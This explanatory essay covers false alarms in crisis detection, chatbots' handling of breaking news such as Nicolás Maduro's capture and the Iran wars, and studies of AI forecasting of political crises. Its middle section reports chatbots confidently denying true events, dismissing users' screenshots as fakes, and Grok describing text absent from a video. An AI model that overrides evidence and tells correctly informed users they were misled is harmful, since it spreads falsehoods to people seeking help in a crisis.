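Suppose a bank's monitoring software finds that withdrawals have tripled. A fault in the data feed may have counted each withdrawal three times. A large local employer may have just paid annual bonuses, which is odd but harmless. Or customers may have lost confidence in the bank and started a run. The novelty score could be the same in all three cases, but the right response is to repair the feed in the first, do nothing in the second and find cash at once in the third.

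Automated systems can raise false alarms, as a Soviet warning system did in 1983 when it reported an American missile attack. They can also reject true reports, as some chatbots did when they called news of Nicolás Maduro's capture fabricated.

The size of the score does not distinguish these cases either. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that losing a whole group of data columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating another column may do serious damage. To tell the cases apart, the bank needs information from outside the detector. It could compare the feed with its own cash balance to find a counting error, or call the employer to ask about the bonuses. A run would probably also show up elsewhere, such as in queues at branches.

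Many organisations have not worked out this step. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found it unclear what to monitor, and that one saw no clear plan for what to do once a system detects an anomaly.

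### Why most crisis alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis once every 43 years on average. Suppose a detector runs every day, never misses a crisis and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days. Forty-three years contain about 15,700 days, so the detector produces about 16 false alarms for each true one. The probability that a given alarm is right is 1 / (1 + 15.7), or about 6%.

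An alarm that is right 6% of the time is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a crisis is starting that day from about 1 in 15,700 to about 1 in 17. That easily justifies an hour of an analyst's time, especially as a false alarm comes only once every two or three years, but not an automatic freeze on bank transfers. A regulator with a hundred such detectors, each watching something different, would face a false alarm about every ten days.

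The assumed false-alarm rate is also strict. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10% in their benchmark tests. At 10%, a daily check would produce about 1,570 false alarms for each crisis.

The answer also depends on what counts as a true alarm. Danielsson's *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024) estimates that banks spend one day in a thousand fighting for survival. That is about 16 days in 43 years. If the detector sounds an alarm on all 16, about half of its alarms are right. But most of those correct alarms come after the first one, when the crisis is probably already in the news.

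Adding a second signal can greatly change the result. The table assumes that people act only when both signals go off on the same day, and that neither ever misses a crisis.

| Signals | False alarms in 43 years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 15.7 | 6% |
| Plus an independent signal with false alarms on 5% of days | 0.8 | 56% |
| Plus an independent signal with false alarms on 0.1% of days | 0.016 | 98% |
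| Plus a signal that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 7.9 | 11% |

Even a mediocre second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two signals calculated from the same share prices are unlikely to be independent, because a bad data feed or an odd trading day could set off both. Share prices and a phone call to a bank's treasurer are closer to independent.

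Requiring two signals also means missing more crises. If each signal independently catches 80% of crises, both will catch the same crisis only 64% of the time. Acting when either signal fires would catch 96%, but with about 31 false alarms per crisis. Too few crises are on record to measure these detection rates well.

### A signal that ranked the COVID crash backwards

Mazumder and Mazumder (2026), in *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, tested a warning signal on several market crises. Their paper is mainly about quantum computing, but this test used conventional calculations. For each window of 500 trading days, they turned returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into a cloud of points and counted the loops in its shape. More loops are supposed to indicate more stress. They chose the alarm threshold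 using windows that began in 2003–2006, and defined a crash as a fall of more than 10% within 90 days.

The signal had an AUC of 0.818 on windows that began in 2007–2010, compared with 0.652 for a simple measure of price volatility. Its AUC was 0.009 on the COVID shock of 2020 and 0.515 on the market decline of 2022.

An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the signal separated crash windows from calm ones no better than chance. An AUC near zero means that it separated them almost perfectly but in the wrong order, with calm windows nearly always scoring higher. A different threshold would not have helped, because AUC depends only on the ranking. Reversing the signal would have raised the AUC to 0.991 for COVID but lowered it to 0.182 for 2007–2010, and nobody could have known in advance which version would work in the next crisis.

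Mazumder and Mazumder offer two explanations. The loops may track only crises that build slowly within the financial system, as in 2008, and not sudden shocks from outside, such as the pandemic. Alternatively, the scale at which they count loops may not suit a market with different price swings, because they tuned it to data from the 2008 period. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

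The figures are shaky. Only 10 of the 64 windows in the 2007–2010 test contained a crash, and consecutive windows share 492 of their 500 days, so they are nearly the same observation. The signal flagged all 10, but it also flagged about 26 windows without a crash. The scale was chosen using data that overlapped with the test period, which may have inflated the 0.818. The COVID data, as described, run from June 2019 to December 2020. That is about 400 trading days, too few for even one 500-day window, so the test must have used shorter windows or earlier data. The study is a reasonable warning against trusting a signal because it worked in 2008, but each test period had only one crisis, so it can't show how often such signals fail.

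## How chatbots handle news that came after their training

A chatbot's training data contains nothing about events after its knowledge cutoff. If a user asks about such an event, the chatbot can search the web, say that it doesn't know, or judge from older knowledge whether the event is likely to have happened. On 3 January 2026, the day US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, two leading chatbots answered from older knowledge and denied that the capture had happened.

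### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

After explosions in Caracas, Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that no credible reporting supported the claim, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, quotes both answers.

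Barrett also asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, for comment. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus notes that Claude and Google did not make the mistake.

Accounts differ on how long the errors lasted. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, the problem seemed fixed. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, describes denials for most of the day and says ChatGPT dismissed even users' screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. When CJR repeated WIRED's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. But the Indian news site Republic World (2026) reported the same day that ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculation when asked a differently worded question, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it.

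Some scepticism was justified that day. Photographs circulated of Maduro under armed guard at an airfield, and the European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found the watermark of Google's AI tools in some of them. The White House had confirmed the capture but had not yet released a picture of Maduro in custody, so a user could have shown a chatbot a true story illustrated with a fake photograph.

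### The decision to search

Most chatbots can search the web, but they don't do so for every question, because searching uses computing power and makes users wait. An automated router uses the question's wording and the conversation around it to determine whether to search. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training. Companies do not disclose how their routers work, according to CJR. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also start a search themselves.

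WIRED attributed the false denials to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR concluded instead that the cause was inconsistent decisions about when to search. The cutoff alone can't explain the error, because the answer changed from wrong to right between 3 and 5 January, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

That comparison leaves other explanations open. Much more coverage was available by 5 January, and OpenAI may have patched this particular answer, as Marcus suspected. Comparing different chatbots on the day of the raid gives better evidence. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists a training cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini 3 models, all on the market by that day. If Claude and Google were using these models, their training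 included no more about the raid than ChatGPT's did. Reliable reports were already online, and a chatbot with an outdated model could find them.

Perplexity's explanation also points to the router. Spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system uses less computing power on questions flagged this way, and its answers may then rely on old data.

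A router has to assess a question before the system looks anything up. A question about the overnight capture of a president may look like a trick or a mistake to a system whose knowledge ends the year before. If this makes the system less likely to search, it will check the most surprising events least often. It would be safer to treat a surprising claim about a recent event as a reason to search. However, Dwyer's explanation covers only one question to one company's product, and something other than the claim itself may have triggered the flag.

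CJR acknowledges that Perplexity's answer was technically accurate, since it described Maduro's status as of late 2025. But Perplexity also told a correctly informed user that they had probably fallen for misinformation. CJR calls it a product defect when a service that advertises live search doesn't use it for a plain question about current events.

### Judging news without looking it up

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested whether models can tell real news from invented news without searching. They assembled 195 sets of five passages about companies and markets, each containing four genuine news passages and one report that an AI model had invented in the style of a news agency. They showed each of the 975 passages separately to four other models, gave them the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models had no knowledge of the period. In a separate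 check on 20 dated events from 2026, all four answered "unknown" for every event.

| Model | Invented reports called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

Together, the models labeled 98% of the invented reports as fabricated, but they also labeled 46% of the genuine passages as fabricated. If one news report in a hundred were invented, only about 2% of the reports they flagged would be fabricated.

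The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, picking the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could evidently rank the passages by how suspicious they looked, but had no clear threshold for rejecting one. The writing style may also have helped, because a program for detecting machine-written text classified about a third of the invented stock-market reports as unlike genuine news. The models might therefore rank a true report of a bizarre event as more suspicious than a well-written false one.

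A language model may also confuse unusual events with impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The test compared the probabilities that each model gave to two nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer in the first sentence, which is odd but possible, and from a brake in the second, which is impossible, although brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do.

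In comparisons where only the impossible word fitted the topic, no model tested did better than chance, and most did worse. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten Pythia models through training, and none rose above chance on these pairs, even though the largest was about 860 times the size of the smallest.

The study is only indirect evidence about breaking news. All its impossible sentences had objects doing things that only living beings can do, and it used just 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The test also did not allow models to reason about a claim before answering, as a chatbot can. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. A model may therefore represent an event's plausibility internally even if the probabilities it gives to sentences don't show it.

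Models can also misjudge what they don't know. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, about 20 events, and the model reported no reliable knowledge of eight of them. The study then looked at false claims about these eight. The model reported having no basis for judging 55–63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge collapse and two other subjects, but only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos. Conspiracy theories about the forum predated the model's cutoff, so the subject was familiar even though the event was new. The same may have happened with Maduro, who had been in the news for years.

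### Grok and the two Iran wars

In two wars involving Iran, the chatbot Grok often made the opposite error and accepted false material as real. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can ask it about a post by tagging it in a reply. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the war, published between 12 and 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification.

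One AI-generated video that appeared to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv drew more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it challenged others to check it with Grok, and Grok contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. Its answers sometimes changed from denial to confirmation within the same minute. Its replies also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

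In the afternoon, a community note (a correction that X users write and rate) appeared under the video. Before that, 31% of Grok's answers had described the video as showing real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Afterwards, Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Its accuracy improved, though some answers still called the footage real.

Accurate news reports could also lead Grok to a wrong conclusion. It said that another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, appeared to be real, and cited coverage from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek as support. The coverage confirmed that Iran had struck Israel but did not show that the video was genuine.

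A second war, between Iran and the United States and Israel, began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. When users asked Grok about genuine footage of the scene, it identified the videos as footage of the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It gave Jakarta as the location of photographs showing the victims' freshly dug graves, then offered a different explanation in other replies. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Iranian fact-checking organisation Factnameh, documents these cases.

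These mistakes are more like the denial of Maduro's capture than the airport error, because Grok rejected evidence of something that had just happened. It also gave the footage a false history. The Peshawar attack is well documented, so Grok may have matched a new event to the best-known similar event in the past.

Factnameh also found that Grok accepted fabrications as real during the same war. One AI-generated video showed a barrage of missiles that made no sound on impact. When asked in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza and said it had nothing to do with Iran. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question.

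Factnameh chose examples of failure, so its article can't show how often Grok was wrong. DFRLab measured an error rate, but only for one video. Both also studied a chatbot that replies publicly on a busy social network, where falsehoods are among the most readily available material.

### Why more scepticism does not solve the problem

Making a chatbot more sceptical could reduce errors like those about Iran, but would probably make errors like the one about Maduro more common. Making it less sceptical would probably have the opposite effect. Without evidence, a chatbot can judge a story only by how plausible it seems, and some true stories seem less plausible than many false ones. Requiring stories to be more plausible would therefore catch more hoaxes but also reject more true stories.

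Suppose users ask about 1,000 startling stories, 950 false and 50 true, and models judge them as accurately as they judged the market news. By Zhang and Stadie's figures, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept none of the false stories but reject 34 of the true ones. GLM-5.3 Flash would accept 78 false stories but reject only 10 true ones.

GPT-5.6 would also accept no false stories, but it would reject only 21 true ones. A model that is better at telling true stories from false ones can make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. The trade-off arises when a developer changes how readily a model accepts stories but doesn't improve its evidence or judgement.

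Scepticism can help chatbots resist propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, but still in a majority of cases. Levante-EMV reports that developers set rules for doubting sensitive claims, especially political ones, to limit hoaxes. If so, a rule that helps against propaganda may have contributed to the denials on 3 January.

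### What routine searching fixes

Evidence from a search can reduce both errors. The largest test comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who questioned six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026. They produced 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories published the same day in six languages. The chatbots had web search switched on and were told to cite any sources they used. The questions also included the date. These conditions encouraged the chatbots to search, whereas in ordinary use a chatbot has to work out for itself that a question needs current information.

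Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% of questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85%, and the older GPT-4o-mini 69%. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off for the North American questions, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would score 20%, so the chatbots could still answer many questions using older knowledge and inference, probably because much daily news continues earlier stories.

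Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In 39% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a related source with different details. It overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in only 8% of errors, or about 1% of all answers. That rate could be higher for an extraordinary event like Maduro's capture, which is harder to believe than most ordinary BBC stories.

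Search quality also depends on the language. Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89–91% for the other five languages. Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and Wikipedia's details could differ from those in the local report. In a crisis, the first accurate reports may well be in a local language.

Searching also did little to stop small errors in a user's question from misleading some chatbots. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions and added "insufficient information" as a possible answer. One question attributed a 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation, though it came from another organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was best at detecting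 such errors, accepted it 20% of the time.

A few weeks earlier, ChatGPT had rejected a true story that sounded absurd. A chatbot that relies on plausibility is likely to make that mistake, and also to accept false details that sound normal, like those in the altered questions.

Noticing a false detail also did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 78% of the false details but scored only 46%. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but its searches often found the correct facts anyway. For a user in a crisis, a warning that the question contains a mistake may be more useful than a correct answer found by luck.

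The headline scores overstate how well chatbots report the news in conversation. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four leading chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer has many more opportunities for error than a choice between five options. Developers have since released stronger models, so chatbots may now be more accurate than these figures suggest.

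### The first hours

Suzgun and colleagues drew all their questions from published BBC stories, so journalists had already found the facts and judged them reliable enough to publish. Chatbots that search routinely can make good use of such reporting, and it was available for the raid on Caracas by the time Barrett asked his questions.

When the first explosions went off in Caracas, nobody had reported the capture. Until an official or a reporter confirmed it, a search could have found posts about explosions and a lot of speculation. Even a perfect router would not have helped, because the fact wasn't online yet. At that stage, the best answer would have been that people were reporting explosions in Caracas and that nobody had established the cause.

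The airport video shows how much a chatbot may depend on human checking. Grok could search throughout, but its answers improved only after X users had written a correction it could cite. Searching more often before then might have turned up more copies of the video, along with real reports of strikes that made it look believable. Counting the posts would not have helped either, because many posts repeating one video are not independent sources.

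At this stage, a chatbot can say what it doesn't know. Developers influence this through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Suzgun and colleagues compared two published examples. Claude's prompt instructs it to say that it often cannot know whether an event after its training cutoff happened. Grok's prompt describes its knowledge as continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's *System prompts* states that chats with web search turned on use other versions, which the company does not publish. Suzgun and colleagues don't attribute the chatbots' different results to these instructions, since the models and their search systems also differ.

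An answer in the spirit of Claude's instruction would have been correct on 3 January both before and after Trump's announcement. But once the first reliable reports appeared, a search would have been more useful, so a chatbot that says it doesn't know still needs to keep checking for news.

Users can help by asking narrower questions. Mahadevan advised against asking Grok "Is this real?" because the question pushes the model to guess beyond what the image shows. He suggested asking it to read any visible text, list the objects and landmarks in the frame, and identify what someone would need to confirm elsewhere.

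Grok did sometimes acknowledge the limits of its information. In June 2025, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same account had earlier posted the story as an April Fools' joke, but the June post drew more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that it consistently responded that it could not verify it.

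## Forecasting wars and other political crises with AI

The chatbots that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture failed to recognise a crisis that had already begun. Forecasting that a crisis will begin is a different task, and so is predicting how it will develop. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war involving Iran began, the question was whether the United States would attack. A day later, people needed to know whether reports of an attack were true, and soon afterwards whether Iran would disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

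A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For instance, web search helps a chatbot recognise an attack, but it can't find reports of an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Why the start of a war is so hard to forecast

Conflict early-warning systems use data to estimate the risk of political violence. One of the best known is ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. These systems use data on a country's recent violence and on things that change slowly, such as its wealth and political institutions. Recent violence is usually the most useful predictor, because wars tend to continue and fighting often returns to places where it recently stopped.

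A calm country has no recent violence to base a forecast on, and the month before a coup can look just like any other peaceful month. Poverty or weak institutions may show that the country is at risk, but they hardly change from month to month, so they give little idea of when a war might start.

The people planning a crisis may also hide it. An army that needs thousands of vehicles may be noticed, as Russia's was near Belgorod, but a few officers plotting a coup may leave almost no trace in public data. A system that always forecasts no change will still be right nearly every month, in countries at war as well as at peace.

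### Two language models against a simple formula

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether language models could forecast escalation in 22 countries. Escalation meant that deaths from armed conflict over 30 days exceeded 130% of their recent level. Most of the countries already had serious violence, so the study is mainly about wars getting worse. It included Belarus and Poland for comparison, and neither had an escalation in the test.

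The language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, received only a country's name and the dates. Nemkova compared them mainly with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a set of numbers into a probability. It used eleven features of the previous 30 days of violence, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising, but not the country's name. Nemkova fitted it to the earliest 60% of each country's months and tested every method on the rest, which gave 660 test cases, including 132 escalations.

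The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of escalations that the alarms catch).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and correct forecasts that nothing will happen don't count toward it. Answering "yes" in all 660 cases would give a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.333. The regression raised 256 alarms, of which 78 were correct, for a precision of 30% and a recall of 59%.

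| Forecaster | F1 on all 660 cases | Escalations caught in the four most heavily covered countries |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on recent violence | 0.402 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0 of 5 |
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.252 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 | 3 of 5 |

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and the country-by-country results support this. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 test months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Both answered "yes" every month for Sudan and "no" every month for Lebanon, which had eight escalations.

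GPT-4o also answered "no" every month for Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, the countries with the most English-language news articles per violent event, so it missed four escalations in Iran and the one in Israel in October 2023. Llama predicted the escalation in Israel, but only because it answered "yes" for Israel every month.

Nemkova links these patterns to news coverage, which ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o also answered "no" every month for five countries with moderate coverage, including Ethiopia, where it missed 11 escalations. Nemkova acknowledges that the study can't establish what caused the patterns.

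The bare prompt largely explains why the models gave the same answer for Sudan every month. The test months ran from late 2023 to early 2026, mostly after both models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models had almost nothing to distinguish one month from another. A person who had read no news since 2023 would probably do the same. This part of the study shows the value of recent data more than a failure of reasoning.

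More worryingly, both models' overall scores fell when Nemkova also gave them the number of violent events and protests a country had recorded in each of three recent months. In the seven countries with the least coverage, GPT-4o's alarms were right 19% of the time. Escalations occurred in 25% of cases, so random alarms would have been right more often. The counts did help in the most heavily covered countries. GPT-4o predicted three of Iran's four escalations, though it still missed Israel's.

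Even so, the regression had better information. Its data were more recent and included deaths, and it learned from 968 earlier cases, while the language models had no examples. Nemkova notes that better evidence, worked examples or retrieval might improve the language models' results. Both language models are now old, and Nemkova adds that newer reasoning models might behave differently.

Five escalations are also too few to say much about surprises. The regression caught all five, but it also raised 17 false alarms in the same four countries, and Nemkova does not show how many of those were for Israel. Its success in Israel is therefore weak evidence that death counts could have predicted the attack of October 2023. The definition of escalation also treats a rise from 10 deaths to 14 the same as a rise from 10 to 1,000.

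### Eleven moments in the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave newer models far more information. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli attack on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. For each moment, they collected news that 12 outlets had published up to then. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and each model received as many of the latest articles as would fit in a prompt of about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

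Five models each gave probabilities for 42 questions whose outcomes could be checked later. The score was 1 minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The models averaged 0.72, compared with 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0.5 for one that always answered 50%.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
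| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new thresholds | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and Iran's leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models reason more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics. A shipping insurer's response to missile attacks follows fairly predictable incentives, while a government may be bluffing, divided or undecided.

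One example is the question of whether Britain would become directly involved. The news included loud demands from opposition politicians for Britain to join the attack, and reports that it had declined to take part in the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to the demands and scored 0.35, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to the military facts and scored 0.82.

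The models did worst on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, with an average of 0.18. They overestimated how readily a government under attack would abandon a treaty. Their weakest economic result, an average of 0.34, was on whether international naval forces would escort merchant ships, which also depended on political decisions. They averaged 0.84 on whether American forces would do so.

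The gap between subjects may partly reflect differences in how hard the questions were. Two of the nine economic questions were whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production and whether importers would look for other suppliers, and a person with no special knowledge could have answered both. Some political questions were just as easy, such as whether anyone would use nuclear weapons, on which the models averaged 0.91. Without scores from human forecasters or a simple baseline on the same questions, it is hard to tell whether high scores came from good reasoning or easy questions.

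The scoring rule also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly judges that an event is 70% likely. It will score 0.58 on average if it answers 70%, but 0.70 if it answers 100%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, perhaps partly because its answers were more cautious. Li, Li and Zhou advise against using the scores to rank models.

One question did concern the start of a war. On 27 February, the models gave an average probability of 81% to direct American strikes on Iran, which began the next day. This was a good forecast, but tensions were already high. The United States had assembled its largest force in the region since 2003, and the articles were full of deadlines and threats.

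The models' forecasts were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of strikes but, in a separate answer, a 60% chance that the United States would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. It gave weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was that the build-up had made it hard for Donald Trump to back down.

Some later news seems to have leaked into the early prompts. Asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, although the study dates that change to 3 March. The same answer listed Iranian missile strikes on American bases, which were the retaliation it was supposed to forecast. This may have happened because news sites often update a page while keeping its original date. The scores for the first days could therefore be too high. The 81% could also be affected, although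 the published extracts from 27 February show no obvious sign of later news.

### AI against expert human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, including ACLED, the database of political violence that Nemkova used. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are.

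Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that around October 2025, superforecasters still led the best language models by roughly one year of AI progress. The institute's central estimate for parity was November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

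The human side of this comparison is partly out of date. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point about teams matters in a crisis, when new information arrives every hour.

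Other contests have more recent human forecasts, and they also show near-parity. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in a separate contest open to humans and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

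AI systems with search are therefore about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear how far this applies to sudden crises. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that the examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which forecasters can largely answer with sports statistics.

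Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying a market is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there may be no market to copy in the first hour of an unexpected coup.

A government in a crisis also wants to know what would happen if it acted, such as whether closing a border would make violence more likely. About a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts in the article expected AI to get better at them gradually but thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

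### How a good average can hide missed crises

Forecasting contests report average accuracy, so a forecaster can have an excellent average while missing every crisis. A common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a contest has 1,000 questions about possible crises, and 10 of those crises occur. A forecaster that always answers 0% has no error on 990 questions and an error of 1 on the other 10. Its Brier score is 10/1,000, or 0.01, which looks almost perfect.

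Now suppose a second forecaster answers 40% on 20 of the questions, and eight of those crises occur. It answers 0% on everything else and misses the other two. Its score is:

(8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² + 2 × 1²) / 1,000 = 0.0068

The second forecaster gave a serious warning of eight crises out of ten, and the first gave none. Yet their scores differ by only about 0.003, less than a fifth of the 0.017-point lead superforecasters once had over the best models on ForecastBench. If crises made up a tenth of a contest's questions, the difference in the overall score would shrink to 0.0003.

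A forecaster who always gave the base rate of 1% would score 0.0099. The second forecaster's error was almost a third lower than this, while the first's was slightly higher. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared six models with the base rate on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, which the models answered without search. On recent questions, four Claude models scored 0.183–0.192, modestly better than the 0.216 from always giving the base rate.

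The same study comes close to separating surprising events from routine ones. Li, Li and Cong measured a question's prominence by the amount of money traded on it. Most of the models did at least as well on prominent questions as on obscure ones for events before the end of 2024, but did worse on prominent questions for events after June 2025. A model's training data may cover a famous past event, but the model loses that advantage when the event is new. However, prominence is a poor measure of surprise, since a scheduled final between two strong teams also attracts a lot of bets.

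ForecastBench's separate scores for dataset and market questions don't isolate surprises either. Scoring only the events that surprised everyone would be unfair, because a forecaster who correctly gives each of 100 possible coups a 5% chance will look badly wrong on the five that happen. A better test would choose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes, then check whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities to the coups that happened than to those that didn't.

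Favoring the status quo raises forecasters' average accuracy but may make them worse at predicting sudden political crises. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but a coup or an invasion suddenly ends the status quo.

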